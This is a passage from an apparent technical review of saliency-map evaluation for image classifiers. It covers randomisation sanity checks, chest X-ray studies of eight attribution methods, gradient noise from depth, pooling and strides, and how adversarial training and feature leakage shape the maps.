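The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the pixel scores kept their signs. When they did, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. In the label test, too, many scores changed sign but the shape of the digit remained. Someone looking at the map could easily think it came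 from a properly trained network.

### Why an edge detector looks convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like the maps of some saliency methods, especially Guided Backpropagation.

A small calculation shows how an untrained network can produce edges in a saliency map. Suppose the network has one filter, which covers two neighbouring pixels with untrained weights of −1 and 2, and its score is the sum of the filter's positive responses. A row of six pixels has the values 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1. The filter's response is 5 on the bright side, 1 on the dark side and −3 across the edge, and ReLU sets the −3 to zero. Leaving out the two end pixels, the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels are 1, 2, −1 and 1. The derivative is 1 in flat areas, whether they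 are bright or dark, and differs only at the two pixels beside the edge.

Adebayo and colleagues worked through the same argument for a 3 × 3 filter. Each pixel's derivative depends only on which of the nine nearby responses are positive. That pattern is constant in flat areas and changes at edges. They suggest, but don't prove, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

Another reason Integrated Gradients reproduces the image is that, with a black baseline, it multiplies the average gradients by the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied photographs by two unrelated sets of random numbers and found that the two products still resembled each other, because the photograph dominated both.

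Medical images can easily produce this illusion. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging, warns that the sharp outlines and recurring shapes in a chest X-ray can make a map seem to follow the anatomy. Many lesions also have visible borders, so a map that mostly traces edges will often trace the lesion, and a viewer who expects to find the lesion there is likely to count the map as a success.

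### Disputes about the tests

#### Signs and zeros

The argument over Integrated Gradients began when a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights gave maps much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected. Their 2018 reply, which has the same title with *A Note about* in front, attributed the result to the way Adebayo and colleagues had measured similarity.

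About 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero for any network, so two maps agree on most of the picture even if they differ on the digit. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if both have zeros in the same half of their places. When they counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation between the trained and randomised maps fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the image by random numbers. When they kept the signs of the scores, it fell to 0.

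The longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues responded to this objection by reporting correlations with and without signs. Its case against Integrated Gradients is therefore mainly that a viewer may see the same bird even though the signs have changed. Sundararajan and Taly partly agreed, writing that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that they themselves had not shown any method to be trustworthy. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped close to zero after they randomised the last layer of an Inception network.

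#### Noise gets the best score

SSIM has the opposite weakness. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise does extremely well on a weight test that uses SSIM. The formula for SSIM contains the covariance of the two maps, which is zero on average for unrelated noise, so a method that ignored the network and produced fresh noise each time would pass easily. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and Binder and colleagues argue that this noise is partly why the maps do so well on the test.

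Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a test of faithfulness, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of a photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the weight test most clearly, found influential patches substantially better than the gradient map or Integrated Gradients did. Blurred photographs are unusual inputs too, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their test is imperfect, but the two tests clearly rank the methods differently.

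Even within one experiment, the ranking of saliency methods can depend on how change in the maps is measured. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing their test, but by SSIM its maps changed about as little as those of Guided Backpropagation.

#### Randomised networks that still work

Randomising a layer may not change a network's output much. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, and the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores because most of the signal went around the layer through a bypass connection. A faithful map should hardly change when this happens. They also showed that regions with strong responses in the lower layers, which were not randomised, are likely to keep contributing to the output whatever random weights the layers above have.

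Unlike a ResNet, CBR-LargeT has no bypass connections, so randomising one of its layers could change its saliency map more than randomising a ResNet layer would, even if both maps were equally faithful initially. This complicates any comparison between the two networks.

#### The task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images made Guided Backpropagation look worse than it is. A picture of a digit contains only the digit. A trained network should rely on it, and a random network will also respond to it because nothing else is there, so the two networks' maps will be alike even if the method works perfectly.

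They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added. In another task, they placed two photographs together and trained an 18-layer ResNet to identify the object in only one of them. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, as did the plain gradient map.

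This is a good defence of the method, but not of the maps that failed. If the trained and random networks give the same map for a bone X-ray, that map is no evidence of what the trained network learned, whether the method or the image is at fault. Neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute that a map should depend on the network it is meant to explain. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only as a yes-or-no check, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

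### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct medical test of these ideas in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used 10,675 chest X-rays from a dataset on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 from one on pneumonia, in which experts had outlined each pneumothorax and drawn boxes around each area of pneumonia. They trained two standard networks, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, on each dataset, starting from weights learned on everyday photographs. The networks were fairly accurate, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.91 for pneumothorax and 0.94 and 0.93 for pneumonia.

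They tested five methods already described: gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. They also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image, and a version of Integrated Gradients smoothed in the same way. The eighth method, XRAI, divides the image into regions and builds a map from those with the highest Integrated Gradients scores.

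#### Localisation

To measure localisation, Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's saliency score as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the expert's region. They then calculated the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every pixel inside the region scores higher than every pixel outside it. They compared the saliency maps with a network trained specifically to find the region, and with an "average mask" made by averaging the experts' regions over the training and validation images. The average mask is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the X-ray being tested.

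| | Pneumothorax (AUPRC) | Pneumonia (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI located the disease better than the average mask, which shows where the disease usually is. A doctor looking for the disease would have done at least as well with that mask as with a map from any of the other seven methods.

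Arun and colleagues also scored maps from networks with random weights. For pneumonia, training improved localisation for gradient maps, Grad-CAM, XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM. It made no significant difference for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. For SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients, the random network's maps matched the experts' boxes better than the trained network's did, so maps can evidently overlap with the disease without any learning.

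#### Sensitivity to weights

The weight test randomised Inception v3 from top to bottom and measured the SSIM between the original and final maps. A method passed if this SSIM was lower than the average SSIM between the trained network's maps of different X-rays. Erasing everything the network had learned therefore had to change the map more than switching to another X-ray did on average.

Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI, which localised the disease best, failed clearly on both. On pneumothorax, its maps for the trained and random networks had an SSIM of 0.814, above the 0.631 limit for passing, so the method was very insensitive to what the network had learned.

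Some of the passes were narrow. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM scored 0.430, just under the maximum of 0.435 for a pass, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.355, just under its maximum of 0.359. These margins are far smaller than the variation between images. Guided Backpropagation also stayed above its maximum until Arun and colleagues had randomised the last layer. Its pass is therefore weak evidence against the failure that Adebayo and colleagues reported.

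Results also varied between two studies by the same group. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a shorter study of pneumonia, used rank correlation and overlap with the experts' boxes instead of SSIM, and ran both the label test and the weight test. Grad-CAM was the most sensitive method on both tests, while gradient maps and smoothed Integrated Gradients barely deteriorated. In the larger study, these two methods passed the weight test on pneumonia. The change of measure may not fully explain the difference, because the trained networks also differed.

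### Two training runs, two maps

The last two criteria are the most relevant to comparing networks by their maps. To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained Inception v3 twice and measured the SSIM between the two copies' maps of the same X-ray. To test reproducibility, they compared Inception v3's maps with DenseNet-121's. They set a somewhat arbitrary minimum score of 0.5 because it is halfway between no similarity and identity. The table shows the datasets on which each method met the lower of the study's standards.

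| Method | Localises better than the average mask | Passes the weight test | Repeatable (SSIM above 0.5) | Reproducible (SSIM above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
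| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

All eight methods failed at least one criterion, and none passed both the localisation test and the weight test on either dataset.

On pneumothorax, six of the eight methods scored below 0.5 for repeatability, which compares maps from two copies of the same network. SmoothGrad scored lowest, at 0.176, and XRAI highest, at 0.643. For reproducibility, which compares maps from two different architectures, every method scored below 0.5, from 0.169 for gradient maps to 0.487 for XRAI. Scores were higher on pneumonia, where XRAI reached 0.836 for repeatability and 0.754 for reproducibility, but SmoothGrad scored only 0.270 and 0.184.

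If a small network and a large one produce different saliency maps, the difference may not be due to size, because two separately trained copies of the large network might differ just as much. For SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients on pneumothorax, Arun and colleagues found that the maps of two different architectures were more alike than those of two copies of the same one. With methods like these, comparing a single pair of networks gives almost no information about the effect of architecture.

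Researchers can address this by training several copies of each network and checking whether the maps differ more between network sizes than between copies of the same size. Rodriguez and colleagues had enough trained copies to do this but did not report the comparison.

A saliency method can have low repeatability without being faulty, because two copies of a network can start from different random values and end up relying on different parts of the image. Faithful maps should then differ, and Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree. The networks trained to locate the disease were much more consistent, with an SSIM of 0.976 between two copies on pneumothorax. However, their training rewards them for reproducing a particular outline, while a classifier can get the right label in many ways. Whether the variation comes from the method or the networks, one network's map is a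 poor guide to how networks of its size generally behave.

A saliency method can be highly repeatable without depending on what the network has learned. XRAI was the most repeatable method but also failed the weight test most clearly. An edge detector would be perfectly repeatable because it gives the same output for every network. Noise lowers SSIM, which makes a method look both sensitive to the weights and unrepeatable. Judging a method on only one of these criteria therefore makes little sense.

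Saliency maps also vary with the method used to make them. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2024) compared methods on 20 networks that diagnosed glaucoma from retinal photographs. For the same network, gradient-based methods mostly agreed with one another, but Grad-CAM and occlusion maps correlated poorly with the rest and with each other.

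### When the prediction changes and the map does not

Randomising a network's weights produces a network that nobody would use. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) left the trained network unchanged and made tiny changes to the X-ray instead, to see whether the prediction and the map would change together.

They trained a 152-layer ResNet and a DenseNet-121 to recognise five findings, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They used 191,229 frontal chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection and kept 202 of these for testing. They examined seven saliency methods: gradient maps, gradient maps multiplied by the image, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI.

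The sensitivity experiment used images altered to reverse the prediction without changing the map. The networks' AUC fell from 0.88 to as low as 0.01, at which a network ranks nearly every healthy X-ray as more diseased than nearly every diseased one. Yet the average SSIM between the original and new maps was at least 0.76. For one patient with a partly collapsed lung, the predicted probability of that finding dropped from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps still highlighted much the same areas.

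In the robustness experiment, the AUC stayed at 0.88, but the saliency maps moved towards a square in the top right corner of the image, where there was no reason to look for disease. The SSIM between the new maps and the intended square was 0.65 with Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 with every other method.

Zhang and colleagues summarised each experiment by correlating the size of the change in the prediction with the size of the change in the map. This "prediction-saliency correlation" runs from −1 to 1, and they regard anything over 0.5 as high. The best method scored 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). They reached similar conclusions with a 50-layer ResNet on 7,022 brain scans.

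They also tested a company's prototype without access to its internals. Altering the X-rays lowered its average AUC on four findings by 8.6%, but its saliency maps stayed very similar, with an SSIM above 0.88. Accuracy fell much less than it did for their own networks, but the result suggests that the problem is not confined to networks that researchers build for experiments.

Two radiologists then looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and tried to pick the altered one in each. One was right 44.8% of the time and the other 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot, and suggest that the better score reflects greater experience. But guessing would give about 50%, so neither reader showed any skill. The lower score is odd, because a reader who saw no difference should not be wrong that often. Perhaps this reader saw a difference but mistook which X-ray was altered, or the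 scoring counted unanswered pairs as errors.

These experiments show that a prediction and its map can fail to correspond, but not how often this happens on ordinary X-rays. Zhang and colleagues searched for images that produced this mismatch, so a low correlation was expected whenever the search succeeded.

A saliency map can be correct even if it doesn't change. A linear classifier's gradient map is the same for every image because it consists only of the sizes of the weights. It correctly shows which pixels matter, even when the prediction goes from one extreme to the other. But it contains no information about what the classifier found in those pixels, which is a serious limitation for a doctor who wants to know why a particular patient got a particular diagnosis.

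The sensitivity results also weaken the case that CBR-LargeT's stable maps reflect robust features. With every method they tried, Zhang and colleagues found stable maps in deep networks whose predictions had collapsed, so a network can produce stable maps and still be very easy to fool.

### How much a pass is worth

Researchers still use the weight test on newer kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. The rank correlation between HiT's original maps and those produced during randomisation was low. The paper concludes from this that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

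That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The maps from any method that passes can be reversed so that the least important region is the brightest. Reversing both maps in a comparison doesn't change the rank correlation between them, so the reversed method also passes the weight and label tests and is just as repeatable and reproducible as the original, even though it points doctors to the wrong part of every image.

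Passing the test does show that the map depends on the network's weights, unlike an edge detector's output. The result applies only to the network and images tested. Arun and colleagues, for example, reached different verdicts on their two datasets. Comparing CBR-LargeT with ResNet-50 would therefore require testing both on each kind of medical image. The untrained networks' maps would also be useful, because if an untrained CBR-LargeT already gave a more concentrated map than an untrained ResNet-50, the concentration could not be a sign that it had learned the disease better.

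Even then, the tests do not distinguish a network that has learned to recognise the disease from one that has learned a shortcut, such as recognising chest drains. In both cases, the map will change when a researcher randomises the network's weights.

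## Can architecture or training change a map without changing what the network uses?

A map that passes a randomisation test depends on the network's weights. Those weights determine both which signs of disease the network uses and how smoothly its output varies between nearly identical images, and a gradient map is very sensitive to that smoothness. ResNet-50 could therefore rely on the same lesions as CBR-LargeT and still have a scattered map, because its gradient is noisier.

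A gradient map records the slope of the score at a single point, and a change to the network can alter that slope a lot while barely altering the score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) illustrates this by adding a small, fast wave to a network's loss. If the wave is 0.001 × sin(10,000x), where x is the brightness of one pixel, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10. The predictions stay practically the same, while the map looks quite different.

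The slope of a trained network's output jumps at many points, wherever a ReLU switches on or off. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the averaging method of that name, suggested that the speckle in gradient maps may be "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". Rodriguez and colleagues instead interpreted the speckle in ResNet-50's maps as marking faint cues that the network uses. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open. It recommends averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies of each image, which gives a cleaner map whichever explanation is right.

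### Does depth scramble the gradient?

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how quickly a network's derivative changes as its input changes. They built networks with random weights, 200 units per layer and a single number as input, and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, and those of a 50-layer ResNet fell in between.

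The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are on for any one input and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. So in each layer, half the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second. After L layers, only 1/2ᴸ of the paths that contribute for the first input also contribute for the second, and they proved that this is also the correlation between the two derivatives.

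Bypass connections slow the decline because part of the signal goes around each layer. For ResNets with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and spread, the correlation falls only as about 1/√L. A plain network with five layers would have a correlation of 1/32, or about 0.03, while a ResNet with 50 layers would have about 0.14. If anything, these formulas predict that ResNet-50's gradients are less scrambled than those of CBR-LargeT, which has no bypass connections.

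I would not put much weight on that prediction either.

The formulas describe untrained, fully connected networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the scrambling to lessen during training. The formulas also relate the derivatives for two different inputs, not for two neighbouring pixels of one map, so the result bears more directly on whether a map stays the same for two nearly identical X-rays than on whether it looks scattered. In convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers, tested on small everyday photographs, the derivatives also lost structure much faster in plain networks than in ResNets as depth increased. Depth alone is therefore a poor explanation for ResNet-50's scattered maps.

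### Patterns left by pooling and strides

Networks shrink their feature maps as they compute a class score, and this leaves a fine pattern in the gradient. One way to shrink a feature map is to move the filter two pixels at a time, called a stride of 2. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, applied to a blank image, with the outputs summed. With a stride of 2, each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, so three pixels in every block of four have a derivative of 1 and the fourth has −1. The gradient therefore has a regular grid even though the image has no features. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border is multiplied by each of the four weights once, so its derivative is their sum, 2. A gradient map drops the signs, which would hide this grid, but weights of different sizes leave a visible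 one.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, has a similar effect. As *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) explains, the gradient passes back only through the most active unit in each neighbourhood. The other units receive no gradient from that neighbourhood, even if their values were almost as high.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the grain in gradient maps by splitting the gradients into coarse and fine patterns. In a version of ResNet-50 for everyday photographs, the fine patterns increased sharply at each max-pooling step. A similar increase occurred in an untrained copy, so at least some of the grain does not come from what the network has learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the grain.

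They then removed the finest patterns from the gradient and used what remained to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, and better than with a shuffled gradient or no gradient. Much of the fine detail therefore seems to matter little for the image changes they tried.

Grain in the gradient may matter more under an attack such as FGSM, because it adds to the total gradient that an attacker can exploit. An architecture with a grainier gradient could have more scattered maps and be easier to fool, while using the same signs of disease as a smoother one. That would fit the main results of Rodriguez and colleagues without requiring their explanation, though they did not test this possibility.

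Herdt and colleagues came closest to changing the architecture while keeping the predictions fixed. In trained ResNets, they replaced every strided layer except the first with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth downsampling step between them. They trained only the replacements, to reproduce the original layers' outputs. The maps became visibly smoother, but ResNet-50's accuracy on everyday photographs fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. For an 18-layer ResNet that detects tumours in microscope slides, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.004.

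This is good evidence that changing the architecture can clean up a map while barely changing the predictions. But the maps were of hidden layers rather than input pixels, and the networks may not have used the images in exactly the same way. When Herdt and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels first from everyday photographs, the modified networks held up better than the originals, by about 12% on average. They suggest that the originals depended on fewer pixels because strides make some pixels count more than others. If so, part of the grain accurately reflected how unevenly the original networks used the pixels.

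### What filter size does

Large filters tend to smooth a gradient map. During backpropagation, the derivative at each position of a feature map spreads over every pixel the filter covers, 49 for a 7 × 7 filter and 9 for a 3 × 3 one. If the weights were all equal and the incoming derivatives were unrelated noise, the larger filter would reduce the noise about 2.3 times (7/3) as much as the smaller one. Real filters have uneven weights, so the effect is probably smaller.

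But filter size can also change what a network learns. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that small filters bias networks towards fine-grained features, because a filter that covers a small area can't respond to only a narrow range of frequencies. A network with 3 × 3 filters might therefore rely more on fine texture, and its speckled map would then be partly right. The paper also reports that vision transformers have much less of this bias but are about as easy to attack overall, so the bias can't be the only reason networks are vulnerable.

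Raghu and colleagues built CBR-LargeT with a stride of 1 for every filter and max pooling after each of the first four convolutional layers. The table compares this design with a typical ResNet-50.

| Property | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-50 | Likely effect on a gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 5 layers | 50 layers | More scrambling with depth, but much less in a ResNet |
| Bypass connections | None | Around every block | Gradients stay more alike for similar images |
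| Shrinking steps | Four max-pooling steps | Mostly strides | Fine grain in both |
| Filters | 7 × 7 | Mostly 3 × 3 or smaller | Smoother for CBR-LargeT |

Filter size is the only property that would clearly make the map smoother for CBR-LargeT, and it is also the property most likely to change the features. Testing a five-layer network with small filters, or a ResNet with large ones, would help separate these effects.

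### Identical predictions with different maps

Two networks can give exactly the same probabilities for every possible image and still have completely different gradient maps. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every class's logit. After softmax, the new probability of class i is

e^(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + g) = (e^g × e^zᵢ) / (e^g × Σⱼ e^zⱼ) = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ.

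Adding the same function g of the image to every logit zᵢ does not change the softmax probabilities, because the factor e^g cancels. But the gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels becomes ∇zᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any function, a map made from this gradient can show almost anything.

Suppose an X-ray has two pixels, x₁ in a lesion and x₂ in an empty corner, both equal to 1. The network's "pneumonia" logit is 2x₁ and its "normal" logit is 0, so the probability of pneumonia is 0.88. The gradient map for the pneumonia logit is 2 at the lesion and 0 in the corner. The next table shows the results for two choices of g.

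| Function added to both logits | Pneumonia logit | Normal logit | Probability of pneumonia | Pneumonia map (lesion, corner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2, 0 |
| 10x₂ | 12 | 10 | 0.88 | 2, 10 |
| −2x₁ | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0, 0 |

The map mainly highlights the corner in the second row and is blank in the third, but all three networks give the same diagnosis for every X-ray, and that diagnosis depends only on the lesion. The networks are also equally easy to attack. An occlusion map made from the logit would also be misleading, because setting the corner pixel to 0 in the second network lowers the pneumonia logit from 12 to 2 without changing the diagnosis.

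The problem disappears if the map is computed from the difference between the two logits, a probability or the loss, because g cancels in all three. Rodriguez and colleagues could have computed their maps from either individual logits or probabilities. If they used logits, part of the scatter could come from a function that ResNet-50 adds to both classes and that doesn't affect the diagnosis.

Such a function can arise without anyone adding it on purpose, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and doesn't directly limit a term shared by all the logits. To explain why maps still look orderly, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a logit also tracks how typical an image is of its class, even though the loss doesn't require this. On an X-ray, normal ribs could then raise the logits for both "pneumonia" and "normal" and appear on both maps.

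To test the idea, they trained four 18-layer ResNets on small photographs in 100 classes, one with ordinary training and three with an extra training term each. The first term encouraged the logits to track how typical an image was, the second discouraged this, and the third penalised large derivatives. The first and third terms gave clearer maps than ordinary training, and the second gave the noisiest. Accuracy was 78.0% with ordinary training, 72.2% with the first term, 74.9% with the second and 76.6% with the third, so the four networks did not compute the same function.

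One comparison by Srinivas and Fleuret avoids this difficulty by testing all four networks' maps on the ordinary network alone. They used each map to pick out unimportant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how much accuracy the ordinary network kept. It kept more accuracy with the clearer maps, which came from other networks, than with its own. Much of the speckle in its own map therefore did not mark pixels that it needed.

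### Why robust networks have clearer maps

Adversarial training acts directly on the gradient. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues expand the loss on an attacked image into the ordinary loss plus terms that depend on its derivatives. For an attack that can change each pixel by up to ε, the first of these terms is ε times the sum of a gradient map computed from the loss. Training on attacked images therefore lowers values across the whole map, and high values remain mainly where the network can't separate the classes without them.

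#### The linear case

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found a more exact link in a simple case. Take a linear classifier with score z = w·x, which gives one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker has to bring the score to zero. Moving the image a distance t changes the score by at most t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and the attacker achieves this by moving along w. The shortest distance to the decision boundary is therefore

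ρ(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖.

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image and its map as α(x) = |x·∇z| / ‖∇z‖, which is large when the two have a similar pattern. For this classifier ∇z is w, so α(x) = ρ(x), and images that are harder to attack have maps that look more like them.

Adding a constant b to the score breaks the equality between the distance and the alignment. The distance becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which can differ from the alignment by as much as |b| / ‖w‖. ReLU networks have many such constants, called biases. If a network had no biases, doubling the brightness of every pixel would double every score, and an approximate version of the distance would again equal the alignment, provided the map used the difference between the two closest classes' scores. When the network has biases, the alignment is only part of an upper bound.

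#### From linear classifiers to deep networks

To test how well the link between distance to the boundary and alignment holds in practice, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with penalties of different strengths on the derivatives of the loss. They used 16 small networks for handwritten digits and a ResNet-50 for everyday photographs, which they retrained at seven penalty strengths. On the photographs, networks with a higher median distance to the boundary also had higher median alignment. On the digits, alignment rose at first and then levelled off.

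Results for individual images were less consistent. In a digit network, images that were harder to attack had better-aligned maps, but within each photograph network the two showed no visible correlation. A clear map of a photograph therefore does not indicate how hard that photograph is to attack. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each network departs from a linear one.

In their 2022 study, Rodriguez and colleagues used CBR-LargeT's focused maps to explain why it was robust, but its robustness may instead have made the maps focused. If robustness tends to make maps resemble the input images, a robust network will often have a clearer map regardless of what it uses to make the diagnosis.

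#### The image is not the lesion

A map can align with an image by matching its ribs, its borders or a bright letter in the corner. Suppose an X-ray has two pixels, one for a marker letter and one for a lesion, with brightness measured relative to the average. Their values are 4 and 1 in every diseased patient, and −4 and −1 in every healthy one. A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the marker and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the lesion, but both classify every patient correctly.

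The distance to the boundary and the alignment are both 4 for the marker classifier and both 1 for the lesion classifier. An attack must therefore change the image four times as much to reach the boundary of the network that relies on the shortcut, and that network's map also looks more like the X-ray. The same ordering holds under FGSM's limit on the change to each pixel. In this example, selecting a network for its robustness and alignment would favor the one that ignores the disease.

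Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, although they expect the two to occur together when the alignment is in the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. They also note that alignment depends on how an image is stored, since shifting all the brightness values by a constant changes the alignment without changing what anyone sees.

### Importance that leaks onto irrelevant regions

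*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests whether the highest-scoring pixels in a gradient map are the most informative. The researchers made two copies of each image, one with only the highest-scoring pixels and one with only the lowest-scoring. They then trained a new network on each set of copies and subtracted the accuracy of the network trained on the lowest-scoring pixels from that of the network trained on the highest-scoring. A positive result means that the map gave higher scores to the more informative pixels.

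For standard ResNets on two sets of everyday photographs, the pixels that the map ranked lowest were better for recognising the object than those it ranked highest whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For simpler fully connected networks, the highest-ranked pixels were better on house numbers, but the map did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothes. After adversarial training, the highest-ranked pixels were better on all four datasets, and stronger attacks during training widened the gap.

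This test measures what a *new* network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the first network used. Shah and colleagues therefore designed images in which they knew which part determined the label. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. The label depended on a handwritten 0 or 1 in one block. The other block contained a square with diagonal lines, which was the same for both labels. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

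Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square left the predictions unchanged on almost every image, so the networks did not rely on it. The standard networks' gradient maps still marked both the digit and the square, while the adversarially trained networks' maps marked only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map marks the places where the digit appears in other images as well as in this one. When they put the digit at the top of every image and retrained the standard networks, the maps marked only the digit. They also analysed a simpler problem with ten blocks, in which the informative block is always one of the first five. They proved that a network can separate the classes by the widest possible margin and still have equally large derivatives for all five blocks, whichever one is informative. The standard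 networks they trained on this problem behaved the same way.

Leakage makes sense because a gradient map shows where a tiny change would move the score, and adding strokes to the other block could make it start to look like a digit. Blanking that block has no effect because it contains no digit, so an occlusion map would show almost nothing there.

Lung disease, like the digit, can appear in different places from one image to the next. A standard network could rely entirely on a patch of pneumonia in the left lung and still have a map that marks the right lung, because other patients had pneumonia there. Such a map would look much like the ones that Rodriguez and colleagues took as a sign that ResNet-50 had learned the wrong features.

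### What six radiologists thought of the maps

Han and colleagues compared three ways of training ResNet-50: standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with separate batch-normalisation settings for ordinary and attacked images. They used 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from CT scans of lung tumours.

Six radiologists rated the maps of 100 images from each collection. A score of 0 meant that the bright spots had no correlation with the disease, and 5 meant that they pointed to it unambiguously. The table gives the average ratings.

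| Images | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, two sets of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The differences are large and statistically significant. All the networks had 50 layers, so a deep network can have a much clearer map without becoming smaller. A function added equally to all the logits cannot explain the improvement either, because the maps came from the loss.

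Even so, the best maps were only moderately useful. Their average ratings all fell between 2 (a "doubtful moderate-degree correlation") and 3 (a definite but partial one) on the radiologists' scale. The six raters were co-authors of the study. They worked independently, but the standard networks' maps looked almost like noise, so a rater could easily have recognised them.

In their preprint, Han and colleagues compared how similarly the layers of each network responded to 202 X-rays. After adversarial training with one set of settings, roughly the first 35 layers carried about the same information, which they suggest made the network in effect shallower. With two sets of settings, the network kept its complexity on ordinary images, and the radiologists rated its maps higher on all three collections. One would expect the opposite if reduced complexity made the maps clearer, but the two networks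 also differed in other ways.

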